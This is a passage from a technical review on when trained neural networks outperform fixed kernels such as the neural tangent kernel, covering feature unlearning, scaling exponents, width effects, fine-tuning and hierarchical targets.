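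A single pass doesn't guarantee that a network keeps the features it learns either. In *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) studied very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained on a fresh batch at every step. The target depended on one direction of the input, and the hidden weights quickly aligned with it while the outer weights changed slowly. In some cases the outer weights then grew without limit and the alignment fell back to zero. The test loss kept falling, but it levelled off at the value for lazy training.

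This can happen when the quadratic part of the target has the opposite sign from that of the neurons. All the neurons start with the same positive outer weight and stay alike, so they can't combine to produce a negative quadratic part. The network can still reduce its error by making the outer weights larger and the alignment smaller, which keeps the linear part and shrinks the wrong-signed quadratic part. The alignment eventually halves each time the training time grows eightfold.

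Smaller initial outer weights can prevent the loss of features. The theorem relies on the two layers changing at very different speeds, which was observed in numerical solutions. In simulations of real networks with 500 and 1,000 neurons, the alignment also declined gradually over 10,000 steps. A network whose outer weights have both signs could represent the negative quadratic part directly, so it may not lose its features in this way.

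## The data sizes, widths and initial scales at which networks overtake kernels

The theorems on learned features leave out constants, so we can't use them to predict whether a given network will beat a kernel on, say, 5,000 examples. To find out by experiment, researchers train a network and fit its NTK on training sets of increasing size, then compare how quickly the two test errors fall.

### The feature-learning gap

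Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, define the feature-learning gap at n examples as

Δ(n) = (test error of the NTK) − (test error of the network).

Here the NTK's predictions come from kernel regression on the same n examples, using the tangent kernel computed before training. A positive gap means the network predicts better.

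On two synthetic problems, fully connected networks with four hidden layers began to outperform their neural tangent kernels (NTKs) at about 1,000 examples, and beyond that point their error was lower by orders of magnitude. The first problem was a staircase function of 30 coordinates, each +1 or −1. Its eight terms are products of between one and seven coordinates, and they can be ordered so that each adds at most one new coordinate. The second was a polynomial of degree 5 that depends on three directions in a 20-dimensional input. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network and its NTK had similar errors until about 10,000 examples.

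The earlier dimension count shows why the gap on the staircase is so large. One of the eight terms is a product of seven coordinates, and there are 2,035,800 ways to choose seven from 30. With 20,000 examples, any fixed kernel can therefore explain at most 1% of such a term, averaged over the possible choices. Since the eight terms contribute equally to the variance, the kernel misses about an eighth of it even if it learns the other seven terms. A network with 2,000 neurons per layer reached a test loss of 2 × 10⁻⁷ with the same number of examples.

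Göring and colleagues also define a critical size, the number of examples beyond which the network's error stays below roughly a tenth of the NTK's. Deeper networks generally had a smaller critical size. In the CIFAR-10 results described earlier, the best kernel made only 2.2 times as many mistakes as the corresponding network, far short of the roughly tenfold gap this criterion requires.

### How much the features change and how much they help

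Göring and colleagues tested whether the gap between networks and kernels is largest when training changes the features most. They measured the change in the tangent kernel as 1 minus a normalised similarity between the kernels before and after training. They then shuffled the training labels, which leaves no useful pattern to learn. If a larger change meant better features, the kernel should change more with the true labels.

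For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the measure did not distinguish true labels from shuffled ones. On the staircase function, the kernel changed more with true labels than with shuffled ones from about 3,000 examples. This difference disappeared when Göring and colleagues multiplied the network's output by 100, but the test error hardly changed.

Multiplying the output makes training lazier, so we would expect the kernel to change less. But a fully lazy network would have had the NTK's much higher error, so the scaled network must still have learned useful features that the measure failed to detect. The two tests therefore show that a large change in features may not help, and that features can help a lot even when they change little by this measure. They don't show that the network could have done as well without feature learning.

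Counting how many of the last hidden layer's leading features are needed to account for 95% of the network's output also failed to separate true labels from shuffled ones. When Göring and colleagues instead counted the features needed to account for the target function, the result closely tracked the test error. This second count is useful for understanding artificial problems, but it can't be computed on real data because the target function is unknown.

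Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, relate generalisation to the shape of the trained features rather than to the distance they moved. They consider networks trained on squared error with a ridge penalty λ. If the network is nearly linear around its final weights, their measure of complexity is

Σ (μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ))²,

where the μⱼ are the variances of the tangent features after training, each taken along a separate direction. With λ = 0.01, a thousand directions of variance 0.01 give a complexity of 250, while ten directions of variance 1 give 9.8, although the total variance is 10 in both cases. Under several assumptions, the expected difference between training and test error is at most of order √(complexity/n). This limits overfitting, but a network with a few strong and useless features would also have low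 complexity, and would simply fit the training data badly.

### Inputs that vary mostly in the relevant directions

How well the initial kernel fits the target seems to explain much of the difference between the staircase function and CIFAR-10. Göring and colleagues found that the NTK's leading eigenfunctions, which kernel regression learns from the fewest examples, captured much more of the CIFAR-10 target than of the staircase function.

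Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, show how the inputs themselves can produce such a fit. In their model, the target depends on d₀ of the d input directions. The inputs have variance r² in each relevant direction and variance 1 in each of the others, where r² is at least 1. For smooth rotation-invariant kernels, the degree barrier from earlier still holds, but with d replaced by an effective dimension:

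d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

The kernel therefore needs about d_eff^k examples to learn the degree-k parts of the target. The formula for d_eff approximates the total variance of an input, d₀r² + (d − d₀), divided by the variance in one relevant direction, r². This ratio is always between one and two times d_eff. The effective dimension is large when each relevant direction contributes little to the variation between inputs, since the kernel computes similarity from all of that variation.

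Ghorbani and colleagues ran simulations with d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16. For these values, the formula gives the following requirements, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

| Variance in each relevant direction (r²) | Share of input variance in relevant directions | Effective dimension | Examples to learn the quadratic part | Examples to learn the quartic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1,024 | 1.0 million | 1.1 trillion |
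| 8 | 11% | 128 | 16,384 | 268 million |
| 64 | 50% | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |

Once half of the variance lies in the relevant directions, the kernel does about as well as it would if those 16 directions were known in advance. Increasing r² further does not improve its performance.

Ghorbani and colleagues proved that the smallest error a one-hidden-layer network of a given width can achieve doesn't depend on r², but the proof doesn't show that gradient descent reaches that error. In their simulations, the test error of trained networks rose as r² fell, but more slowly than the kernel's, and stayed substantially lower.

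Ghorbani and colleagues then tested the idea on images. Most of the variation in images is in low frequencies (broad areas of light and dark), and labels also depend mostly on these, so images resemble the bottom row of the table. On unmodified Fashion-MNIST images, a network with one hidden layer, its NTK and a random-feature model had similar accuracies. They then added noise to the high frequencies of both training and test images, which spreads the variance over more directions without removing the useful ones. The accuracy of the kernel and random-feature models fell rapidly, while the network's fell much less.

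They also did the opposite, replacing the low frequencies with random noise of the same mean and covariance. The inputs still varied mostly in low frequencies, but only the high frequencies carried information about the label. The NTK's accuracy again fell faster than the network's, for fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. A small gap on ordinary images therefore partly reflects how well those images suit kernels, and the gap can widen if the images change.

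### When a smooth target favours lazy training

Kernels can also generalise better than networks. In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) found that the NTK had lower test error than wide, fully connected networks trained in the feature-learning regime on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They averaged the predictions of networks with different initial weights, so the extra error from random initial weights can't explain this result.

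They explain this by the number of neurons the solution relies on. Networks that start from small weights, or train with slight weight decay, tend to find solutions with a small F₁ norm. With n training examples, these solutions rely on at most on the order of n distinct neurons. Each ReLU neuron adds a crease, where the function's slope changes abruptly. Lazy training spreads the function over all the neurons, which smooths out the creases.

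Relying on few neurons helps if the target depends on a few directions but hurts if it varies smoothly in every direction. Petrini and colleagues studied random target functions on a sphere in d dimensions, using networks with one hidden layer. If the target is smooth enough, the squared test error falls like n^(−β), where

- β = (2(d − 1) + 2)/(d − 1) for the NTK
- β = (2(d − 1) + 6)/(d − 1) for random features
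- β = ((d − 1) + 3)/(d − 1) for feature learning.

For d = 5, these exponents are 2.5, 3.5 and 1.75. Ten times as much data therefore cuts the error by a factor of about 316 with the NTK and about 56 with feature learning. For rougher targets, all three methods have the same exponent, which depends only on the target. The formulas come from a scaling argument rather than a full proof, but they agreed with numerical experiments, including one with a constant target.

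The smoothness that matters for images is probably insensitivity to small deformations, since a slightly stretched picture of a shoe is still a picture of a shoe. Petrini and colleagues deformed test images so that each pixel moved by one position on average, and compared the change in the output with the change caused by random noise of the same size. On all three datasets, lazily trained networks were less sensitive to deformations. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that the other networks' greater sensitivity caused their extra errors.

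Small initial weights can therefore help or hurt a fully connected network relative to a kernel. They help when the target depends on only a few directions in the input, and hurt when the target is smooth or the inputs are ordinary images. This pattern doesn't hold for all architectures. Petrini and colleagues note that modern image networks become less sensitive to deformations as they learn features, for reasons that remained unclear.

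### Rates of improvement with data

Which method has the lower error may depend on the size of the training set, so Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared how quickly the error falls as the data grow. They trained a Myrtle convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large synthetic version of CIFAR-10, and fitted a curve of the form n^(−β) to its test error. They also fitted curves of the same form to the test errors of the network's NTK at its actual width and at infinite width.

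They also extracted tangent kernels from networks already trained on a fixed number of images. The table lists the exponents and how much more data each implies is needed to halve the error.

| Method | Exponent β | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times |
| NTK at the network's actual width | 0.185 | 42 times |
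| Kernel extracted after training on 16,000 images | 0.103 | 840 times |
| Kernel extracted after training on 64,000 images | 0.097 | 1,270 times |

The ratio between the errors of the infinite-width NTK and the network grows slowly, like n^0.094, so ten times as much data raises it by only 24%. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images, a difference in rates this small could easily look like a constant gap of a few percentage points. On the staircase function, by contrast, the network's error drops abruptly once the network has found the relevant coordinates.

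The last two rows show that a network's features keep improving as it sees more data. A kernel extracted from a network trained on n images, then fitted to the same n images, does about as well as the network. But if the number of images used to learn the features stays fixed, adding data for the final fit helps much less. The kernel from 64,000 images outperformed the one from 16,000 even though its exponent was slightly lower, so a low exponent doesn't mean that an extracted kernel predicts badly.

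The features also kept improving during training. When Vyas and colleagues extracted kernels at different times in a single run, the kernels' test error barely changed over the first 140 batches, about half a pass through the data. It then fell at a constant rate on logarithmic scales until the network had nearly fitted its training set. Earlier work had suggested that the kernel changes quickly at first and then settles.

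Vyas and colleagues compared each network only with its own NTKs, so a different fixed kernel might improve faster. They found similar patterns in a task using photographs of house numbers, but present their results as examples rather than a rule for all datasets.

### Width and learning rate

Vyas and colleagues scaled their networks so that each would become its NTK at infinite width, which means any advantage over the kernel should disappear as the network widens. At practical widths, the advantage showed little sign of disappearing. The exponent was 0.276 with 16 channels in the first layer, 0.307 with 64 and 0.279 with 1,024, all well above the infinite-width kernel's 0.213.

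Greater width had a clearer effect on small training sets. With 4,000 images, the network's test error first fell as the network widened, then rose towards the error of the infinite-width NTK. The rise was larger for a different convolutional network trained on 1,000 images of house numbers, with widths of up to 4,096 channels. The error of the NTK at the network's actual width kept falling towards the same limit. So under this scaling, the network's advantage over the kernel is largest at an intermediate width.

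*Beyond Scaling Curves* (Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues, 2025) looked for the width at which feature learning starts to disappear under a standard choice of initial weights. In experiments on small image datasets, the largest width that still supported feature learning was less than a tenth of the width of a typical large language model. Language models may still learn features, because a network approaches its kernel when its width is large compared with its training set, and language models train on far more data than the networks in these experiments.

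Width also has less effect if one adjusts the training to it. A method called μP sets each layer's learning rate according to the network's width, so that the hidden features change by a similar amount at any width. St-Arnaud and colleagues note that μP is equivalent to the mean-field regime for networks with one hidden layer. Göring and colleagues found that with μP, the critical training set size stopped depending on width once the network was wide enough to represent the target. They attribute the dependence on width under standard scaling to poorly chosen training settings.

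The exponent depends on the learning rate even at a fixed width. Tripling the learning rate raised the exponent of Vyas and colleagues' network from 0.307 to 0.333, and dividing the learning rate by ten lowered the exponent to 0.262. Using the whole training set at each step, removing momentum or training to convergence instead of stopping early left the exponent between 0.29 and 0.31. The network's exponent stayed above the kernel's after each of these changes.

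### Targets that are hard for the initial kernel

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, worked out when feature learning should improve the rate. Their model is a two-layer linear network whose inputs are the eigenfunctions of the initial NTK. Training can strengthen or weaken combinations of these features but can't add new ones.

Suppose the kth eigenvalue of the kernel falls as k^(−α), and the part of the target beyond the first k eigenfunctions has variance about k^(−αβ). The larger β is, the better the kernel suits the target. If the network is very wide and the noise from random batches is negligible, the test error after t steps is about t^(−β) with fixed features. With feature learning, it is about t^(−2β/(1 + β)) if β is less than 1, and still about t^(−β) otherwise.

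| β | Exponent with fixed features | Exponent with feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

A rough calculation shows where the new exponent comes from:

1. After τ steps with fixed features, the weights of the fitted function have a squared length of about τ^(1−β). If β is less than 1, this keeps growing, because the target has an infinite norm under the kernel.
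2. In a two-layer linear network, the tangent kernel grows in proportion to the length of these weights, which is about τ^((1−β)/2). Learning speeds up by the same factor.
3. With this acceleration, t steps achieve as much as τ = t^(2/(1+β)) steps with fixed features.
4. Substituting this into τ^(−β) gives an error of about t^(−2β/(1+β)).

If β is greater than 1, the weights approach a finite length, so the speed-up is at most a constant factor. This lowers the error without changing the exponent. Bordelon and colleagues argue that real datasets usually have β below 1. In their experiments with nonlinear networks, on functions defined on a circle and on image classification, the exponent also improved only for hard targets.

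This improvement concerns training time, and therefore computation, rather than the size of a fixed training set. The analysis assumes that every step uses new examples, whereas Vyas and colleagues reused examples when training their networks. In this model, the error that remains because the network has too few parameters also shrinks at the same rate whether features are learned or fixed.

*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives exponents for how error falls with the number of examples in two simple types of network that learn features. The exponent depends on the weight decay and can change as the dataset grows, with plateaus where more data hardly help. An exponent measured over a limited range of dataset sizes, as in the experiments on dogs and horses, may therefore not hold for much larger datasets.

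### Transformers and fine-tuning

The theory of training transformers from scratch mostly covers the lazy regime. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) gives an upper bound on the error that eventually falls like C^(−1/7), where C is the amount of computation, so halving the bound takes 128 times as much computation. According to the paper, feature learning could improve on this rate, but extending the proof to transformers with several attention layers remains an open problem. The result therefore provides a baseline but doesn't estimate how much real transformers gain from learning features.

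Fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model trains further on a new task, is a more natural candidate for kernel behaviour because the weights often move only a little. Malladi and colleagues proved that fine-tuning a language model can follow its kernel if the task comes with a suitable prompt. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026), in a review of this work, notes that the result depends on specific conditions on the prompt and the scale of training. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) later extended the stability of the NTK to sufficiently wide pretrained networks, including transformer decoders.

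Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* that Malladi and colleagues' own experiments did not always show kernel behaviour. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tried to enforce it by penalising the squared distance from the pretrained weights. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

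On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, a penalty of strength 10 reduced the distance the weights moved to 0.35, from 0.96. The difference between the outputs of the model and its linearised version fell from 1.47 to 1.12, and accuracy stayed at about 79.6%. A penalty of 50 lowered accuracy to 74.6%. On a test of whether film reviews are positive, a penalty of 10 reduced the difference from 2.79 to 2.30 and accuracy from 91.6% to 91.2%.

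However, penalties between 0.1 and 2 increased the difference on the film reviews to between 2.96 and 3.40, even though the weights moved less than they did without a penalty. Staying close to the pretrained weights therefore didn't reliably keep the model close to its linearisation. The accuracies are also for the fine-tuned model, so they don't show how well the kernel would have predicted.

Even when fine-tuning behaves like a kernel method, the kernel comes from a network that has already learned features from a large amount of text. It does not depend on the new task's labels, but nobody could have specified it before pretraining. A comparison relevant to fixed kernels in general would use the tangent kernel of an untrained transformer.

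## Deep networks compared with compositional random features

A compositional random-feature model has the depth of a deep network, but its hidden layers are not trained. If a trained network with the same architecture predicts better, the most likely reason is that training improved its features.

On images, convolutional networks lead by a few percentage points. The lead could be much larger for targets that combine simple parts into more complex ones. Theorists have proved that deep networks can learn some of these targets efficiently, but they have proved much less about how poorly shallow or fixed-feature models do on them.

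### Building a compositional kernel by hand

Suppose every input has length 1 and each hidden neuron outputs √2·σ(w·x), where σ is the ReLU and the entries of w are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. In a very wide layer, the similarity of two inputs is the product of a neuron's outputs on them, averaged over the neurons. The factor √2 keeps each input's similarity to itself at 1.

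For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the weighted sums are the two entries of w, which are independent. The ReLU of each sum averages 1/√(2π), or 0.399, so the similarity after one layer is 2 × 0.399² = 0.318, up from 0.

In the second layer, the weighted sums for these inputs have a correlation of 0.318. In general, a similarity of u in one layer becomes

κ(u) = (1/π)(u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²))

in the next, a formula that Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, use to build deep ReLU kernels. Applying it repeatedly gives the following similarities.

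| Inner product of the inputs | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.318 | 0.494 |
| 0 | 0.318 | 0.494 | 0.605 |
| 0.5 | 0.609 | 0.684 | 0.738 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each entry of the kernel matrix depends only on the inner product of the two inputs, so the degree barrier for rotation-invariant kernels applies at any depth.

A convolutional kernel applies κ to each pair of patches, averages the results and applies κ again. Suppose two images have two patches each. If one pair of patches is identical and the other has similarity 0, the average after the first layer is (1 + 0.318)/2 = 0.659, and the final similarity is κ(0.659) = 0.720. If both pairs have similarity 0.5, the final similarity is 0.684. A two-layer fully connected kernel gives 0.684 in both cases because the overall similarity is always 0.5. The convolutional kernel can therefore detect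 a shared patch without training.

### Networks and their matching kernels on CIFAR-10

Daniely and colleagues compared ten trained networks with random-feature versions of their compositional kernels. Nine of the networks had two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer, and the tenth had a single fully connected hidden layer. Both methods used randomly altered copies of the training images, and each kernel had a million random features.

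To generate these features, they did not need to run a frozen network. The kernel function for the ReLU can be written as

κ(u) = 0.318 + 0.5u + 0.159u² + …,

where the coefficients are positive and add up to 1, so one can treat them as probabilities. A new feature is a constant with probability 0.318, a copy of a feature from the layer below with probability 0.5, and a product of two such features with probability 0.159. The average over many draws gives the same kernel as an infinitely wide frozen network, and a typical feature is cheap to compute.

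| Architecture | Random features, test accuracy (%) | Trained network, test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, best | 72.9 | 77.1 |
| Convolutional, average of nine | 71.3 | 75.4 |
| Fully connected | 60.0 | 55.1 |

The convolutional networks beat their kernels by 3.3 to 5.3 percentage points, while the fully connected network did 4.9 points worse than its kernel. On average, switching to a convolutional architecture added about 11 points for random features and 20 for trained networks. The same two architectures were best and the same three were worst under both methods, so an architecture that works well when trained tends to work well as a fixed kernel too.

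The gap is probably not due to using too few random features. Daniely and colleagues proved that, for suitably bounded features, the error from using a finite number of features is comparable to the error from limited data once there are about as many features as examples. This comparison used a million features for 50,000 original images. The networks were fairly narrow, with 64 channels per convolutional layer, so some of their error may have come from their random initial weights. The fully connected result also provides little evidence about depth, because that architecture had only one hidden layer.

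### Why extra layers add little to a fully connected kernel

Bietti and Bach (2021) proved that fully connected ReLU kernels of different depths can represent essentially the same functions. For inputs on a circle, one can see why by looking at two inputs separated by a small angle θ. Their inner product is cos θ, and each application of κ adds about θ³/(3π). After L layers, the similarity is approximately

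cos θ + Lθ³/(3π).

The angle between two inputs is never negative, so the second term is really |θ|³, which isn't perfectly smooth at zero. This roughness determines how well the kernel can represent rapid oscillations. The kernel's weight on a wave that oscillates k times around the circle falls like L/k⁴. Extra layers multiply this weight by a constant but don't change how fast it falls. (The one-layer kernel without biases also misses odd frequencies above 1.)

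The NTK has a sharper kink at θ = 0, so its weights fall more slowly, like D²/k² for a kernel of depth D. Depth again changes only the constant. Depth can still affect test error by changing how quickly the kernel learns different parts of a target, as Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) note in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*.

Convolutional kernels are an exception, because depth lets them combine information from small patches into larger ones. Suppose a target is a sum of cubic functions that each depend on one 3 × 3 patch of a greyscale image with 1,024 pixels. Nine pixels have 165 cubic products, while 1,024 pixels have about 179 million. A kernel built from patches therefore covers far fewer functions, even though its features are fixed. According to *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, infinitely wide convolutional networks can adapt to the spatial scale of such a target and avoid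 the usual steep growth in the number of training examples needed.

*A Class of Random-Kernel Network Models* reports that a two-layer model needs fewer random features than a one-layer model for a target that applies a tent-shaped function to the output of a one-layer kernel. The claimed advantage grows with the square of the target's steepness.

This is weak evidence that depth helps in general. The distribution of random weights gives a probability of 1/8 to each of the three neurons that make up the target, so the target's components are built into the design. The argument also uses an upper bound on the one-layer model's random error in place of the actual error. Finally, it counts random features, not training examples.

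### A sawtooth that is simple only for deep networks

Ganguli and Constantinescu studied a target for which depth matters much more. It repeatedly applies the tent function

τ(z) = 2σ(z) − 4σ(z − ½),

which doubles z up to ½ and then falls back to 0 at z = 1. Applying it three times to 0.3 gives 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. After L applications, the graph is a sawtooth with 2^(L−1) peaks, although a network needs only two neurons in each of L layers to compute it.

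They compared the NTK with the best possible method for learning networks of this size, whether or not gradient descent can carry it out. For the sawtooth, their upper bound on this method's squared error is about 144L⁴/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their lower bound on the number of examples the NTK needs is of order 4^L, for any fixed kernel depth. With L = 10, 144L⁴ and 4^L are similar, at 1.4 million and 1.0 million. With L = 20, they are 23 million and 1.1 trillion.

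The number of examples the NTK needs grows exponentially with the depth L, but the exponent seems to depend on the ridge penalty λ. The NTK gives the sawtooth's main frequency a weight of about 1/4^L, so λ has to be smaller than this to preserve that frequency. If λ is about 1/n, this takes about 4^L examples. With a smaller λ, a standard calculation suggests that about 2^L are enough, because the kernel only has to estimate about 2^L frequencies.

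However, Ganguli and Constantinescu note that gradient descent fails to learn the sawtooth even at moderate depths, so the result doesn't mean that trained networks do better. A short description in terms of layers can make a target statistically easy, but a learner also needs a way to find the layers.

Among the other targets tested, the NTK did as well as a trained network or better on smooth functions. On sparse parities, a trained network with one hidden layer had a test error four to six orders of magnitude lower than the NTK's. That result supports the claim that learning features improves generalisation, but it isn't evidence for a benefit of depth, because the network had only one hidden layer.

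### Learning a small hierarchy from its labels

In 2024, Cagnetta and colleagues introduced the random hierarchy model, in which a network's lower layers can learn something useful before its higher ones. The model generates inputs from labels, much as a grammar generates sentences. A rule replaces the label with s symbols, and further rules replace each of those with another s. After L levels, the input has sᴸ symbols. Each symbol has m possible replacements, and no two symbols at the same level share one.

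Here is a small example with s = 2, L = 2 and m = 2:

| Symbol | Possible replacements |
|---|---|
| Label X | AB or BC |
| Label Y | BA or CC |
| Label Z | CA or AC |
| Hidden symbol A | ab or ca |
| Hidden symbol B | bb or ac |
| Hidden symbol C | ba or cc |

The label X might become AB, and then A might become ca and B might become bb. The learner sees the input cabb and the label X but never A or B. There are 24 possible inputs, and a learner that treated them as unrelated would have to see every one.

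A better approach is to record which labels occur with each pair of letters at the start of an input:

| First pair | Labels that occur with it |
|---|---|
| ab or ca | X and Z, equally often |
| bb or ac | X and Y, equally often |
| ba or cc | Y and Z, equally often |

Pairs with the same hidden symbol have the same label statistics, so the learner can group them without knowing the rules. The same groups apply to the second pair of letters. Replacing each pair with its group leaves six possible inputs, each with a single label.

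Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proved that a deep convolutional network can learn such hierarchies. Their network has L layers and processes s symbols at a time, so its architecture matches the hierarchy, but the rules aren't built in. They train it one layer at a time by gradient descent, using only inputs and labels. Under mild conditions on the rules, about mᴸ examples and a polynomial number of steps are enough.

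Cagnetta and colleagues conjectured that a shallow network needs about m^(sᴸ) examples. With m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, that is 16.8 million, compared with 512 for the deep network. If m and s stay fixed while the input gets longer, the number of examples needed grows polynomially with input length for the deep network and, if the conjecture holds, exponentially for the shallow one. The evidence for the conjecture consists of experiments and heuristic arguments, and Ren and colleagues' theorem covers only the deep network.

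A hierarchy isn't enough by itself. Suppose the label + becomes AA or BB, the label − becomes AB or BA, A becomes 00 or 11, and B becomes 01 or 10. The label is then the parity of four bits. Every pair of bits occurs equally often with both labels, so the label statistics can't be used to tell which pairs belong together. Ren and colleagues therefore require the label to be correlated with the lower levels of the hierarchy.

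Training one layer at a time is also risky, because errors in a lower layer can grow as they pass through the higher ones. Ren and colleagues cite an example by Allen-Zhu and Li in which layerwise training fails. In the random hierarchy model, once we know a group's hidden symbol, the particular pair of letters gives no further information about the label, so treating pairs in the same group differently in the lower layer would not help predict it.

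Other work studies functions with continuous inputs. According to Ren and colleagues, several papers, including one by Dandi and colleagues (2025), show that three-layer networks can learn compositions of two simpler functions more efficiently than two-layer networks or kernels. For the target functions that Dandi and colleagues study, each stage of learning reduces the number of dimensions that matter for the next.

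Dandi and colleagues also proposed targets for deeper networks and conjectured that no fixed number of layers is enough for all of them. They proved only that, under extra conditions, training on these targets finds features that have some correlation with the right ones. The proofs that training succeeds with a deeper network and fails with a shallower one only compare three layers with two.

### When the training data include intermediate labels

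*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) proved a result for much deeper hierarchies by giving the learner more information. Each training example comes with a complete list of yes-or-no labels. The simplest labels depend on the sign of a low-degree polynomial in the input, and the others depend in the same way on simpler labels. The training data doesn't mark which labels are simple.

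Suppose the input has 100 coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the hardest label is the product of ten of them in unknown positions. The list also includes the 100 coordinates and the products of the first two of these ten, the first three, and so on up to the first nine. This makes 109 labels, and each product is a simpler label multiplied by one coordinate.

To learn the hardest label, a learner only needs to find the right pair of labels among 5,886 possible pairs. By the formula used for guess and check, 133 examples give a 99% chance of finding a pair whose product predicts that label with at least 90% accuracy. A fixed kernel fits each label separately, so the intermediate labels don't help. There are 17.3 trillion possible products of ten coordinates, so by the usual dimension count a kernel needs at least 8.7 trillion examples to explain half the variance of such a label, averaged over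 the possible positions.

Daniely's network consists of residual blocks, which add a correction to their input:

x + W₂σ(W₁x + b).

The weights W₁ and b are random and frozen. Training adjusts only W₂, one block at a time. Each step therefore fits a linear classifier to random features, which is a convex problem. Once the early blocks predict the simple labels, later blocks can use those predictions as inputs.

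If every label depends on at most K simpler ones, the number of examples the theorem requires is polynomial in the number of labels, with an exponent of 2K + 1. For the 109 labels above and K = 2, this factor alone is 109^5, or about 15 billion. The remaining factors push the bound above even the kernel's requirement, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an advantage at this size. But as the products get longer, a polynomial requirement eventually falls below the kernel's exponential one. Daniely describes the bounds as probably far from optimal.

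The theorem's main advance is that the hierarchy can be as deep as any polynomial-size circuit, whereas earlier results covered targets that much shallower circuits can compute. The theorem itself doesn't include a lower bound for kernels or shallow networks.

It is unclear how often real data include such intermediate labels. Daniely argues that people supply many of them, such as when they label wheels and windows as well as cars. Daniely also modelled a teacher's brain as a simplified circuit and proved that enough labels based on random majority votes of the circuit's components create a learnable hierarchy. But real training examples usually come with only some of the labels that apply to them. Without intermediate labels, the hardest label could be a cryptographic function that no practical method can learn.

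In the networks studied by Daniely and by Ren and colleagues, the nonlinear features within each layer are random and frozen, as in a random-feature model. Training adjusts only a linear map that passes information to the next layer. A compositional random-feature model has no such trained map, so its lower layers never use the labels. The proofs therefore support learning what to pass between layers, but they don't show that gradient descent has to train all the layers together.

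### Drawing new weights from a trained network's covariances

Guth and colleagues tested how much of a trained network's performance remains after replacing its weights with random ones. Their "rainbow" networks keep only the covariance of each layer's weights, which describes how strongly the neurons respond to each direction of their input.

Suppose training increases the variance of the first layer's weights to 9 along a direction u and leaves it at 1 in all other directions. Newly drawn Gaussian weights with the same covariance will also respond strongly to u, although no individual neuron matches one in the trained network. In a wide layer, using them has the same effect as stretching the inputs by a factor of 3 along u and then applying ordinary random features.

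The procedure for a deep network is as follows:

1. Train the network and estimate the covariance of the weights in each layer.
2. Draw a new first layer of Gaussian weights with the estimated covariance.
3. Find the rotation that best matches the new layer's outputs to the original layer's outputs on the training images.
4. Rotate the next layer's covariance accordingly, draw new weights from it and repeat.

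The rotation is necessary because the new neurons are in a different arrangement, and without it the next layer would respond strongly to the wrong combinations of neurons. Guth and colleagues proved that, as the layers widen, networks drawn in this way converge to the same function. This function belongs to a kernel that depends on the training data through the covariances.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used networks with seven hidden layers, which apply fixed wavelet filters across the image and learn only how to combine channels. At the largest width, the trained network reached 92% accuracy and the redrawn network reached 85%. Retraining the last layer on the redrawn features raised the latter to 89%. Most of what the network had learned was therefore in the covariances rather than the exact weights.

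The redrawn network's 89% is higher than the 83% that Guth and colleagues give as a ceiling for most untrained hierarchical convolutional kernels. But they also cite an untrained kernel that reaches 90%, and Adlam and colleagues' best fixed kernel later exceeded that. The redrawn network is therefore better evidence about what training changes than about the limits of fixed kernels.

Training changed the covariances mostly by stretching the initial weights along a few directions, which left the neurons' relative positions almost unchanged. In a network with three hidden layers and a width of 128, about 30 directions in the layer examined contained nearly all the information needed for classification.

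Many of these directions could be approximated without labels, by finding the directions in which the previous layer's outputs varied most. This worked better in the early layers than in the later ones, where the labels mattered more. Part of what looks like supervised feature learning may therefore come from the structure of the images.

The approximation worked less well in narrower networks, and on ImageNet it was inadequate at the widths used in practice. Guth and colleagues also note that the approximation relied on the fixed wavelet filters, since a single Gaussian distribution can't reproduce the variety of filters that ordinary convolutional networks learn. Because the covariances came from a network trained by gradient descent, the experiment doesn't show that another method could have found them.

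### Adapting a kernel without backpropagation

Recursive feature machines, introduced by Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2024), find useful directions without training a network. They start with an ordinary kernel and repeat three steps:

1. Fit kernel regression to the training labels to get a predictor f.
2. Calculate how f changes with its input at each training example, and average the results in the matrix M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.
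3. Use M to change the kernel's measure of distance, so that directions in which f changes rapidly count for more.

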